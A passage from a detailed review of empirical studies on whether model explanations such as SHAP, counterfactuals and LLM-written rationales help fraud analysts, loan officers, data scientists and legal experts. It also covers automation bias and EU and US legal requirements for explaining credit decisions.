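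Only five of the study's 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. About half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, but for four of the five datasets, fewer than one in seven claimed to know the subject area. The professionals worked somewhat faster than the others but were no more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not separately report how explanations affected the professionals, so their main result is mostly about people who don't review fraud for a living.

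### Quality measures and people's ratings

Developers often choose between explanation methods using automatic measures, such as sparsity and the deletion test for faithfulness. Sparsity is the degree to which an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, and developers usually assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether explanations that did better on such measures also got better ratings from people, after adjusting for case difficulty and participants' experience.

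None of the measures had a positive association with clarity or confidence. Filling in zeros did best on the deletion test, but participants found its explanations the most confusing. They also often found the filtered conditional version confusing, and it was the sparsest. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence too, possibly because the chart always showed four bars. When one input receives nearly all of the attribution, the other three bars are close to zero, and the model may seem to have based its score on very little information.

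These results are a good reason not to use a deletion score in place of asking people whether an explanation is clear. They are weaker evidence that such measures are unrelated to usefulness, because the researchers compared the measures with ratings, not with accuracy. A more faithful explanation that doesn't raise confidence isn't necessarily flawed, since Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard higher confidence without higher accuracy as a danger.

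### Higher confidence and automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias, which is closely related to overreliance, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues looked for this bias in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and concluded that explanations create a severe risk of it.

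Their concern is reasonable, but the gap doesn't show that people followed wrong scores more often. A participant could make exactly the same decisions as before and simply feel surer of them. It is also possible for overreliance to rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model's score points to the wrong decision in 200 of 1,000 cases:

| Invented example | Right scores followed | Wrong scores rejected | Correct decisions | Wrong scores followed |
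|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 700 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 800 | 50% |
| With explanations | 750 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 800 | 75% |

In the online loan experiment by He and colleagues, explanations made people follow both good and bad advice more often. To find out whether the same happened here, researchers would have to count how often participants followed wrong scores with and without an explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, treats accepting incorrect output as the sign of automation bias. It cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

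The closest figure in the fraud study is an odds ratio of 0.19 for the error in the model's score, meaning that participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the score was further from the truth. They may have been following the score, but some cases are hard for both people and models. The figure combines reviews with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made the problem worse. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have released the individual reviews, including the model's prediction and the participant's decision, so other researchers could do the count.

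Participants' confidence also fell when the score was further from the truth, and fell much more when the model was uncertain. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, explanations raised the share of decisions that analysts were sure about by more than 10 percentage points. More confident analysts could have escalated fewer purchases, but the escalation rate did not change significantly. Higher confidence could still do harm in ways that none of these studies measured, for example if a reviewer skips a phone call because she already feels certain.

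### How firm the null results are

In the comparison of Shapley variants, the odds ratio for accuracy with the conditional version was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their true accuracy with one could be from about 67% to 81%. A fraud department would care about a change of that size. A large improvement is unlikely given these results, but a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible.

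In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 102 students to judge whether a model had correctly flagged people as earning more than $50,000. The students were right 59% of the time before seeing SHAP values and 61% afterwards. Showing that an effect is negligible requires a test designed for that purpose, and theirs indicated that the true difference was smaller than 5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence of no meaningful effect than the fraud studies offer, but it comes from students doing a simplified task. The students also judged each case without SHAP first and may have been reluctant to change their answers, which would make any effect look smaller.

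The three fraud studies are not independent. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro co-wrote all three, and the first two used the same analysts. Both researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, as do most of their co-authors on the first and third studies. A vendor would normally prefer to find that explanations help its customers, so this connection makes the disappointing results more credible, if anything. It is more of a concern for their advice about which Shapley variants to use, since Feedzai has to choose one for its own products. Most of the second study's authors were from universities, and Carnegie Mellon University provided some of its funding.

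The fixed order of the stages is a more serious weakness in the first two studies. Analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may partly explain why they were faster with it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the variants at random.

### Slower decisions and written narratives

The comparison of Shapley variants isn't a good test of loan officers, although two of its five datasets were about credit. The researchers estimated one effect for all five datasets together, few participants knew the subject, and participants couldn't phone an applicant or ask for a bank statement. Unlike a reviewer with half an hour, a fraud analyst with a minute usually can't investigate an entry that an explanation highlights. More time wouldn't necessarily make people less likely to follow bad advice, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time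 pressure and automation bias as inconclusive and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Work routines, as well as time, may be why explanations seemed to help Lu and Zhang's microloan evaluators but not these analysts. Both groups had plenty of data, but experienced fraud analysts may already check the address, device and card history on every purchase, in which case highlighting them adds nothing. An evaluator with 70 facts about an applicant may not have such a settled routine. Guo and colleagues suggest first testing people without explanations to find out what information they fail to use, then choosing explanations that supply it. None of the three fraud studies did this.

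After the first alert, a fraud investigator may spend much longer gathering evidence from several sources, which is closer to reviewing a loan file. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes several systems that use language models to write up these investigations. It argues that evaluations should cover how useful the write-ups are to analysts and whether they encourage automation bias. One of the systems investigates card fraud. Its developers say it produces analyst-style logic, but they tested it on 500 investigations without comparing it with human analysts.

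*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a month of live use by three full-time analysts looking for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The analysts said that the written narratives reduced their mental effort and let them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. They also liked being shown warning signs that they didn't normally monitor, which should be a useful kind of help if Guo and colleagues are right. But an analyst who uses narratives to decide which alerts to investigate could drop a real case because its narrative was unconvincing, or waste hours on a false one because its narrative was well written. We can't tell from the analysts' favourable feedback how often either happens.

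*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) warns against treating a written rationale as evidence that the decision behind it is good. It recommends testing a language model by comparing its verdicts with the simplest alternative, a cut-off applied to the existing fraud score. To test whether the model's narratives help analysts, a fraud department could give analysts the same alerts with and without the text and count the frauds they miss.

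## Tests of whether more faithful explanations are more useful

Developers of explanation methods generally assume that explanations help readers more when they describe the model more accurately. This would be true if accurate explanations helped people understand the model better, and if that understanding led them to make better decisions with it. The house-price experiments cast doubt on the second condition, because people who saw how the simple model worked were best at predicting its estimates but worse at correcting its mistakes.

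In the comparison of eight Shapley variants, none reliably improved decisions, but the variants differed in more than their faithfulness. For example, some concentrated the attribution on fewer inputs. A cleaner test would make an explanation less faithful and change nothing else.

### Four levels of accuracy

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran such a test with 200 people in the UK and US, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of jagged lines, like charts of a share price, and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The researchers simulated the AI, which followed a simple rule. They added a peak to every A line and a valley to every B line, and each peak or valley covered 15% of the line's length. The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so the added part was hard to find by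 eye.

The explanation was a coloured band marking the part of the line that the AI had based its answer on. It didn't show whether that part was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to work out the rule. To make the explanation less accurate, the researchers slid the band sideways. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the band lay over the right part of the line. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

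| Accuracy of the explanation | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| People who named the right pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% accurate than with fully accurate ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the effect of using the 85% accurate explanation could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2.

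Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% accuracy, below which further inaccuracy in the explanations makes no difference. But people with the 70% explanations were already close to guessing and couldn't do much worse, so the results would look about the same if performance declined steadily until it reached chance.

With fully accurate explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% accurate, nobody got more than 75% right. Accurate explanations therefore seem to have made it possible to learn the rule, but didn't ensure that people learned it. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name the right pattern.

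During practice, only the group with fully accurate explanations clearly rose above chance. The misplaced bands probably stopped people from learning the rule, not just from applying it later. A loan reviewer also learns about a model from many explanations, so small errors in each could leave her with a poor idea of how the model behaves.

She might not realise this. About 40% of people given 70% accurate explanations said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given fully accurate ones. Self-ratings correlated modestly with performance when the explanations were fully accurate, and hardly at all otherwise. A lender therefore can't tell whether its explanations are accurate enough by asking staff if they understand them.

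The percentages can't be used as a target for credit models. They measure how much of a band was in the right place, which is different from what a deletion test measures, and nobody knows where SHAP or LIME would fall on this scale. The simulated AI was also always right, so an accurate explanation of its reasoning also pointed to the correct answer. When a credit model is wrong, an accurate explanation describes bad reasoning, and the experiment didn't test whether people would notice the error.

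### How people read a chart of attributions

Credit models use tabular data, a set of named facts about each applicant, and people may read explanations of such data differently from a band on a line. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied this by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers. They then gave a similar task to 335 people online, after turning away another 165 who failed questions about how the display worked. The cases came from datasets on wine, forests and personal income, with five facts per case.

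Each participant saw no explanation, a full feature attribution from SHAP or LIME, or a cut-down version that scored only the inputs supporting the prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies, wrote a small computer model of each, and matched participants' answers to the strategy that fitted best. The table shows how common each strategy was with the cut-down version, as a range across the three datasets.

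| Strategy | What the reader does | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Works out which way each input points and adds up the scores | 37–39% |
| Salient-features categorization | Looks at the inputs with the highest scores in this case and recalls earlier cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Sensitive-features categorization | Relies on the same few inputs every time and ignores the explanation | 22–35% |
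| Importance categorization | Compares the pattern of scores with earlier patterns and ignores the applicant's values | 3–7% |

Adding up the scores generally produced the most accurate predictions, and relying on the same few inputs produced the least accurate. With the full attribution, everyone whose answers looked better than random guessing added up the bars, though some took a shortcut by looking only at the longest bars or counting how many pointed each way. Counting is risky; in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a participant agreed with a biased prediction because the applicant had more negatives than positives.

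The layout of a SHAP chart makes it natural to add up the bars. On the earlier scorecard, someone could predict the rejection from the three contributions without knowing what card utilisation is or wondering whether the missed payments really happened. But a loan reviewer already knows that the model rejected the applicant, so she learns nothing from working out the total and needs to question the individual bars instead.

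The cases that participants judged without any explanation give better evidence of learning. Those who had practised with explanations generally predicted the AI's output more accurately than those who had never seen one, so they had learned something about the model that they could use later. But many of them went back to relying on a few favourite inputs once the explanations were removed.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used their computer models to simulate readers of different explanation methods. The simulated readers did somewhat worse with LIME's attributions than with SHAP's, possibly because LIME was less faithful. This would support the idea that faithfulness helps readers, but no people took part, and readers programmed to add up attributions will do better when the attributions add up correctly. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

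### Whether people understand the inputs

An accurate attribution is little help to someone who doesn't know what the inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a lender that turns down an applicant because her "income" and "character" were too low. Income is clear enough, but it's unclear what "character" means.

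Rossberg and colleagues developed a questionnaire about how well people think they understand a model's inputs. They tested it with 1,440 people, who each rated three of nine inputs from medicine, hiring and lending. One of the nine was credit score. The answers formed two groups. One was about knowing what the input measures and whether a value is high or low, and the other was about whether using the input for the prediction is sensible and fair. For numerical inputs, the correlation between the two groups was only about 0.5.

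A loan officer might therefore be sure that a credit score belongs in the model without knowing much about what goes into it. Suppose a SHAP chart shows one negative bar for her applicant's credit score and another for missed payments. She may count these as two independent warnings, although the missed payments have already lowered the credit score. Both bars could still be faithful to the model. The questionnaire might not reveal her mistake, because it records how well people believe they understand an input without testing them on it.

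In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to choose a model's inputs. They used data on telephone customers who might change provider and on medical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they took the eight or nine most informative inputs and kept the five that people had rated easiest to understand. A comparison model used the five most informative inputs, however obscure. The researchers then turned each model's SHAP values into sentences.

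Sixty people chose between the two explanations of the same case. They preferred the one with familiar inputs 62% of the time for the telephone data and 67% for the medical data. When another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, the difference was not significant. The preference may be real but small, and nobody checked whether participants had understood what they read.

The two models were about equally accurate, which suggests that using familiar inputs did not reduce accuracy. But both used only five inputs. On the medical data, a model with all 24 achieved a balanced accuracy of 83%, compared with about 75% for either of the smaller ones. (Balanced accuracy gives smokers and non-smokers equal weight.) A lender that wanted short explanations might similarly lose little accuracy by replacing an obscure input, but much more by dropping most of the others. An advantage of the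 approach is that the model uses the familiar inputs, so an explanation can be simple without misdescribing the model.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can also make attributions easier to read by turning them into ordinary sentences. But those sentences may sound right even when they don't describe the credit model accurately.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using 39,239 Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression and a gradient-boosted tree model to predict default, then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the inputs behind individual predictions.

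In the first test, the prompt contained the correct ranking, based on SHAP for the tree model and on the weights for the regression. The language models copied it correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 answers. The other answer misnamed an input about delinquencies, giving the period as the past two months instead of the past two years. This could easily mislead a loan officer, since a recent delinquency is more worrying than an old one.

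Copying a list is much easier than explaining it. The answers contained no sentences, so the test couldn't detect the kind of mistake Pratama and Tseng found, in which the text described factors as raising an applicant's risk when they lowered it.

In the second test, the language models saw the applicant's details, the predicted probability of default and whether the borrower had defaulted, but no ranking of the inputs. They had to name the four most important of 24 inputs, sometimes after seeing two solved examples. The table shows the average share of the true top four that they found.

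| | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | Tree model, no examples | Tree model, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would find about 17% of the right four on average. Without examples, two of the three language models did worse than that on the regression. They probably named the inputs that usually matter in lending, while the regression depended on others. Even with examples, the best result was only about two of the four.

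All three language models are well behind current ones, but a better one would face the same obstacle. Many different credit models could give the same applicant the same probability, and the prompt gave little indication of which one had. Geng and colleagues sensibly recommend using language models to put existing attributions into words, not to generate their own.

A language model can also predict credit risk and explain its own predictions. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared such explanations with the models' behaviour. They prompted three small open models to estimate the probability that Lending Club borrowers would repay, and used SHAP on 250 loans to measure how each input affected the estimates. They separately prompted each model to classify an input's effect as positive, negative or neutral.

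The paper's abstract reports that the models' stated reasons often didn't match the SHAP values, but the paper's detailed comparison supports a weaker claim. It covers two inputs for three models and contains one clear mismatch. All three models stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but SHAP showed that high ratios raised Gemma-2-9B's estimate of that likelihood. The models were also asked about the input in general, so they could answer from common knowledge about lending. The question didn't test whether a model could correctly explain its decision on a particular loan.

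Another result from AlMarri and colleagues shows why a plausible explanation is a poor guide to a model's quality. They trained a conventional gradient-boosted tree model, which predicted repayment better than any of the language models. According to its SHAP values, higher interest rates *raised* the predicted chance of repayment, perhaps because another input, the loan's risk grade, already accounted for most of the risk. The language models treated high interest rates as a bad sign, as most loan officers would. A reviewer who chose a model by how reasonable this part of its explanation looked would have picked one of the less accurate ones.

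### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

An experiment outside lending tested whether a language model's written reasons improve people's decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 entries to a health innovation competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the participants were experts, and GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or reject each entry. One group worked without the AI, another saw only its recommendation, and a third also saw a written rationale.

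Across 3,002 decisions, people with the AI were 19% more likely to reach the verdict it recommended, and they were most likely to follow it when it recommended rejection. Adding a written rationale to the recommendation increased compliance but did not improve decisions. People were more likely to follow the AI when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

A 2026 version of the study, described by Wright in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reaches a more negative conclusion about explanations. AI recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. People who read the rationale rejected more ideas that deserved to advance and were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The researchers think people relied on the rationale instead of doing their own checking.

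The 2025 paper reports that both groups with the AI did better than people working alone, so the two versions differ on whether the rationale wiped out the AI's benefit. In both, the rationale added no benefit. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a panel of four experts set the standard for a correct decision, so that standard was also a matter of judgement. The researchers did not compare more and less faithful rationales, so the experiment shows only that a written reason can persuade people without helping them.

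The Harvard summary, which describes an earlier version, calls the written rationale "particularly effective" and notes that screeners were more likely to follow it. A lender could make the same mistake by judging explanations on how often staff accepted the model's recommendations. The lender would also have trouble noticing the extra wrongful rejections.

### Four combinations of faithfulness and usefulness

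The applicant on the earlier scorecard illustrates how an explanation's faithfulness can differ from its usefulness. The lender rejected her partly because of two payments that somebody else missed.

| | What the reviewer reads | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and useful | Missed payments −30, card utilisation −30, income +10 | She has bank statements that show no missed payments, so she corrects the file and approves the loan |
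| Faithful but useless | The same three figures | She has only the file, finds the missed payments believable and confirms the rejection |
| Unfaithful but persuasive | A well-written paragraph about the applicant's short time in her job | The scorecard doesn't use time in the job, but the reason sounds sensible, so she never checks the missed payments |
| Simplified yet useful | A note that missed payments lowered the score, with a reminder to check whose they are | She phones the applicant and discovers the mistake |

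The explanation is identical in the first two rows, and only the reviewer's other information differs. We therefore can't tell how useful an explanation will be just by comparing it with the model. The false collection account in the FCA's experiment is most similar to the case in the first row.

The unfaithful paragraph harms this decision because it hides the entry that the reviewer needed to question. If the rejection were correct, she would reach the right answer despite the paragraph. A lender that looked only at its correct decisions might never discover that the paragraphs were false.

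The short note leaves out card utilisation, which lowered the score as much as the missed payments did. A note that mentioned only utilisation would do equally well on a deletion test, but the reviewer would then check the wrong line of the file. The lender can't know in advance which entry is false, but when two inputs matter equally to the score, it can put first the one that its staff can check and that is more often recorded wrongly.

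## Studies of those who check the model itself

Before loan officers use a model, other people have to decide whether it is fit for use, and a fault they miss can affect every applicant. Data scientists build and test the model, validators look for reasons to reject it, risk managers decide whether to approve it, and lawyers judge whether the explanations that go to customers meet the lender's legal duties. Explanations might help these specialists more than they help loan officers, because the specialists can study the training data, compare thousands of files and run the model on any case they like.

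### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each participant got US census data, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and one of two explanation tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so anyone can plot exactly how an input such as age affects the prediction.

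The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For one, they imitated careless handling of missing values by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. They then asked participants how age affected income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. The data covered home equity lines of credit, and the fault with missing values affected the average age of a borrower's accounts.

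| Planted fault | Found by, Kaur and colleagues | Found by, Baghele |
|---|---|---|
| Average filled in for missing values | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| One category split under three names | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Same information in two inputs | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Numbers grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |

Across both studies, participants found the missing-value fault 13 times out of 21, probably because it put a visible spike in the chart. They found the other three faults 11 times out of 63. Each question named the faulty input, which data scientists at work would first have to pick out from dozens of others. But they would have days to study the data, while the ING sessions lasted about an hour.

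Some of those who noticed a fault did nothing about it. One participant in the first study saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." At ING, someone called the jump interesting and then gave the explanation the highest possible rating for reasonableness. The explanation helped another participant spot a possible proxy: the age of a borrower's accounts might stand in for the borrower's own age, which Baghele lists among protected features. But the proxy seemed acceptable to this participant, who reasoned that older people are less risky because they have more money.

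Neither study had a comparison group without explanations. The results show that data scientists can miss most of a model's faults while using these tools, but not whether they would have found more or fewer faults without the tools.

### Willingness to approve a model

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

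People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Few people in any group voiced suspicions. Overall, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment, 14% were neutral and 18% gave it a low rating. One of the sceptics noticed that marital status was the top predictor of income and asked whether a lender should approve married people and not single ones.

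Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score shown on the chart for a single prediction, and 55% misunderstood it completely. These figures may somewhat underestimate how well working data scientists understand the chart. The researchers recruited partly through social media and discarded 56 of the original 253 responses for gibberish or copied text, so some of the remaining participants may not have tried very hard.

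People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This somewhat supports using a model that people can inspect directly, especially since the two models were about equally accurate. But the tools also drew their charts differently, which may explain part of the gap.

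The data scientists at ING were much more cautious than the survey participants, with an average rating for deployment of 2.85 out of 7. They cited the model's low accuracy, the lack of information about correlated inputs and their own trouble understanding the explanations, and several wanted to ask business colleagues whether the patterns made sense. But a bank that rejected this model for low accuracy without finding the fault in the data could build a more accurate one from the same data.

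Neither study set out to test validators. A validator might be stricter than the colleague who built the model, because a validator's job is to challenge it. But validators would be reading the same charts, and one ING employee who described validating models told Baghele in an interview beforehand that output from such tools was harder to interpret than ordinary statistics.

### Faults that nobody has described in advance

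Two experiments with image models tested whether explanations reveal a fault when the person checking doesn't know what to look for. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal-recognition models. The testers saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

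The table shows the median rating with each of three ways of making the heat map.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They made little use of the heat maps. When the model relied on the background, most people said the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model.

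This is discouraging for lending, because a validator can't see from a loan file that a prediction is wrong the way most people can see that a poodle isn't a beagle. She has to wait for repayment data or find the fault some other way.

The second experiment, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), compared people who were told about possible spurious signals with people who weren't. A spurious signal is a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of young children. Some of the models in the experiment relied on such a signal. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model.

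Only one of the three types of explanation helped, and only when participants had been warned and the signal was visible. This type measured how strongly the model responded to a concept that somebody had defined beforehand, such as the tag.

A faulty model can produce normal-looking explanations for every case that lacks the signal, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose a credit model wrongly penalises people from one college, which 1% of applicants attended. A validator who reads the explanations for 100 randomly chosen files has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing nobody from that college. If one such file turns up, she still has to realise that the effect shown for college is a mistake. The 2022 study also found false alarms, in which feature attributions pointed to a signal that the model didn't use.

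Credit data are easier to check than pictures in one respect, since every input has a name. A validator who sees "college" near the top of a global explanation can ask why it is there. That advantage mostly disappears when several ordinary inputs act as a proxy only when combined.

### Ways to find faults without explanations

Adebayo and colleagues tested more directly which of their models were faulty. They added the signal to images without it and counted how often the model switched to the answer associated with the signal. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. A lender could similarly change the college on 1,000 rejected applications and count how many the model would then approve. This test doesn't require anyone to interpret a chart, but someone must first suspect that the college affects the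 model's decisions.

Simple data checks would have found most of the faults that the data scientists missed. Counting how often each value occurs would show an unusual number of people aged exactly 38. A list of job categories would show "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt.", and comparing every pair of inputs would reveal the two that carried the same information. Software can run these checks on every input within seconds, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The arbitrary ranges are harder to detect this way because someone has to judge which ranges are sensible.

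To find out whether a model misjudges how risky people are, a lender needs an outcome test, which compares the model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. Data checks can't show this. Suppose the lender follows 1,000 women and 1,000 men who scored just above the cut-off, and 40 of the women default compared with 60 of the men. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. It suggests that the model overstates women's risk and has probably rejected some women just below the cut-off who were as safe as men it approved. Attributions couldn't reveal this, because they contain no information about repayment.

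Comparing error rates across groups would be even more direct. The most useful rate for finding discrimination is the share of each group's good borrowers whom the model rejects, but a lender rarely knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. It can compare approval rates instead, if it knows or can estimate who belongs to each group. Earnest allegedly never ran this kind of test, which requires no explanation software.

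These tests show that something is wrong but not where. Comparing attributions across groups can then point to the input responsible, so it seems sensible to look for a gap first and use explanations to find its source. Neither Kaur and colleagues nor Baghele tested this order, because they gave nobody ordinary checks in place of the explanation tools.

### Legal experts and a refused loan

Lawyers, by contrast, examine explanations to decide whether customers could use them to challenge a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) put this question to experts on AI and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They contacted about 30 people. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

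The experts played the part of a bank's legal adviser. The bank used a random forest to turn down two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. For each refusal, the experts saw general facts about the model and a SHAP chart of the inputs that mattered most overall. They also saw two of the following three explanations of the individual decision:

- A SHAP chart for that customer.
- A table with two counterfactuals.
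- A rule that led to the refusal, paired with a rule that would have led to approval.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One said the charts were unclear even to someone who had read a paper or two on the subject. They thought the overall SHAP chart was nearly useless to customers because it contained nothing about their own cases. One expert suspected it would mislead people into thinking that moving money from a savings account to a current account could improve their chances.

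Opinions of the individual explanations varied more. The experts liked the detail in the counterfactuals, and one pointed out that customers could use them to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But another couldn't see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. A customer's SHAP chart might show her where to ask further questions, but the experts strongly doubted she could use it to verify that the decision was lawful and fair. Several wanted plain text alongside the charts.

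Some of the experts also wanted a justification. An explanation might show that a short credit history counted against a customer, but to contest the refusal she would need to know why the bank considers that a fair and lawful reason. Even a faithful feature attribution doesn't contain that information, so the bank would have to supply it.

The experts' answers hardly differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. The researchers had asked them to judge the explanations, not the decisions, so this doesn't show that they missed the mistake. The study records a few specialists' opinions about what ordinary customers would understand, and no customers took part. State and colleagues therefore present it as an illustration of how legal experts reason and don't conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR.

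### What the law requires

European law gives rejected applicants several rights to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of a poor score from the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. As Bauer and colleagues explain in their white paper, the court held that the GDPR entitles her to all relevant information about the procedure and principles behind the score, in concise and intelligible form. A company can't defeat this right just by calling the information a trade secret.

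Two other laws give people a right to an explanation. When a lender assesses a borrower automatically, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive lets the borrower ask for human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation, and a review of the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role when a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. All three laws require explanations to be understandable in some sense, but none requires a lender to show that readers understand them or can use them to find mistakes.

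Bauer and colleagues describe a 2025 judgment in which a regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, was more specific about content, ordering a credit bureau to disclose what a person's score would have been without each piece of data. On the earlier scorecard, the rejected applicant's score without her missed payments would be 580 if the lender replaced them with the average number of missed payments, or 590 if it replaced them with zero. With a more complicated model, the answer could also mislead her, because two inputs that share a penalty can both look harmless when each is removed separately.

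Article 14 of the AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk credit models so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't explicitly require a test of whether explanations help them do so. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

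The US rule on refusal notices requires only brief reasons and doesn't make lenders test whether applicants understand them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued guidance on model risk that covers validators. They told banks to have independent and competent people challenge each model and to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance predates SHAP by six years and doesn't require evidence that explanations work for the people who read them.

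### Different explanations for different readers

*Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a policy letter from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt, argues that no single explanation can serve everyone. Developers want to find bugs, lenders want to comply with the law, consumers want to contest a decision or improve their chances, and supervisors want to know how a model treats the whole market. One document for all of them could overwhelm consumers and still leave out what supervisors need.

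One proposal includes two standard reports. The consumer's report would give the main inputs in her own case and some realistic counterfactuals, and state clearly how uncertain the explanation is. The supervisor's report would show which inputs the model relies on overall, how stable the explanations are, and measures of fairness across groups.

The proposal fits the evidence that proxies are nearly invisible in a single file. It also relies on more than explanations, because the fairness measures would come from comparing results across groups. A supervisor who received only SHAP charts would be in much the same position as the data scientists who missed the planted faults.

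Bauer, Franke and colleagues want accredited independent bodies to produce the reports, partly because a lender could choose settings that hide a problem. In their earlier white paper, they warn that the choice of comparison group can conceal gender's effect. For example, suppose a linear model takes 10 points off every woman's score. If half of the comparison group are women, SHAP gives a female applicant's gender a contribution of −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5. If everyone in the group is a woman, the contribution is −10 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the penalty does not appear in the chart even though the model still applies it.

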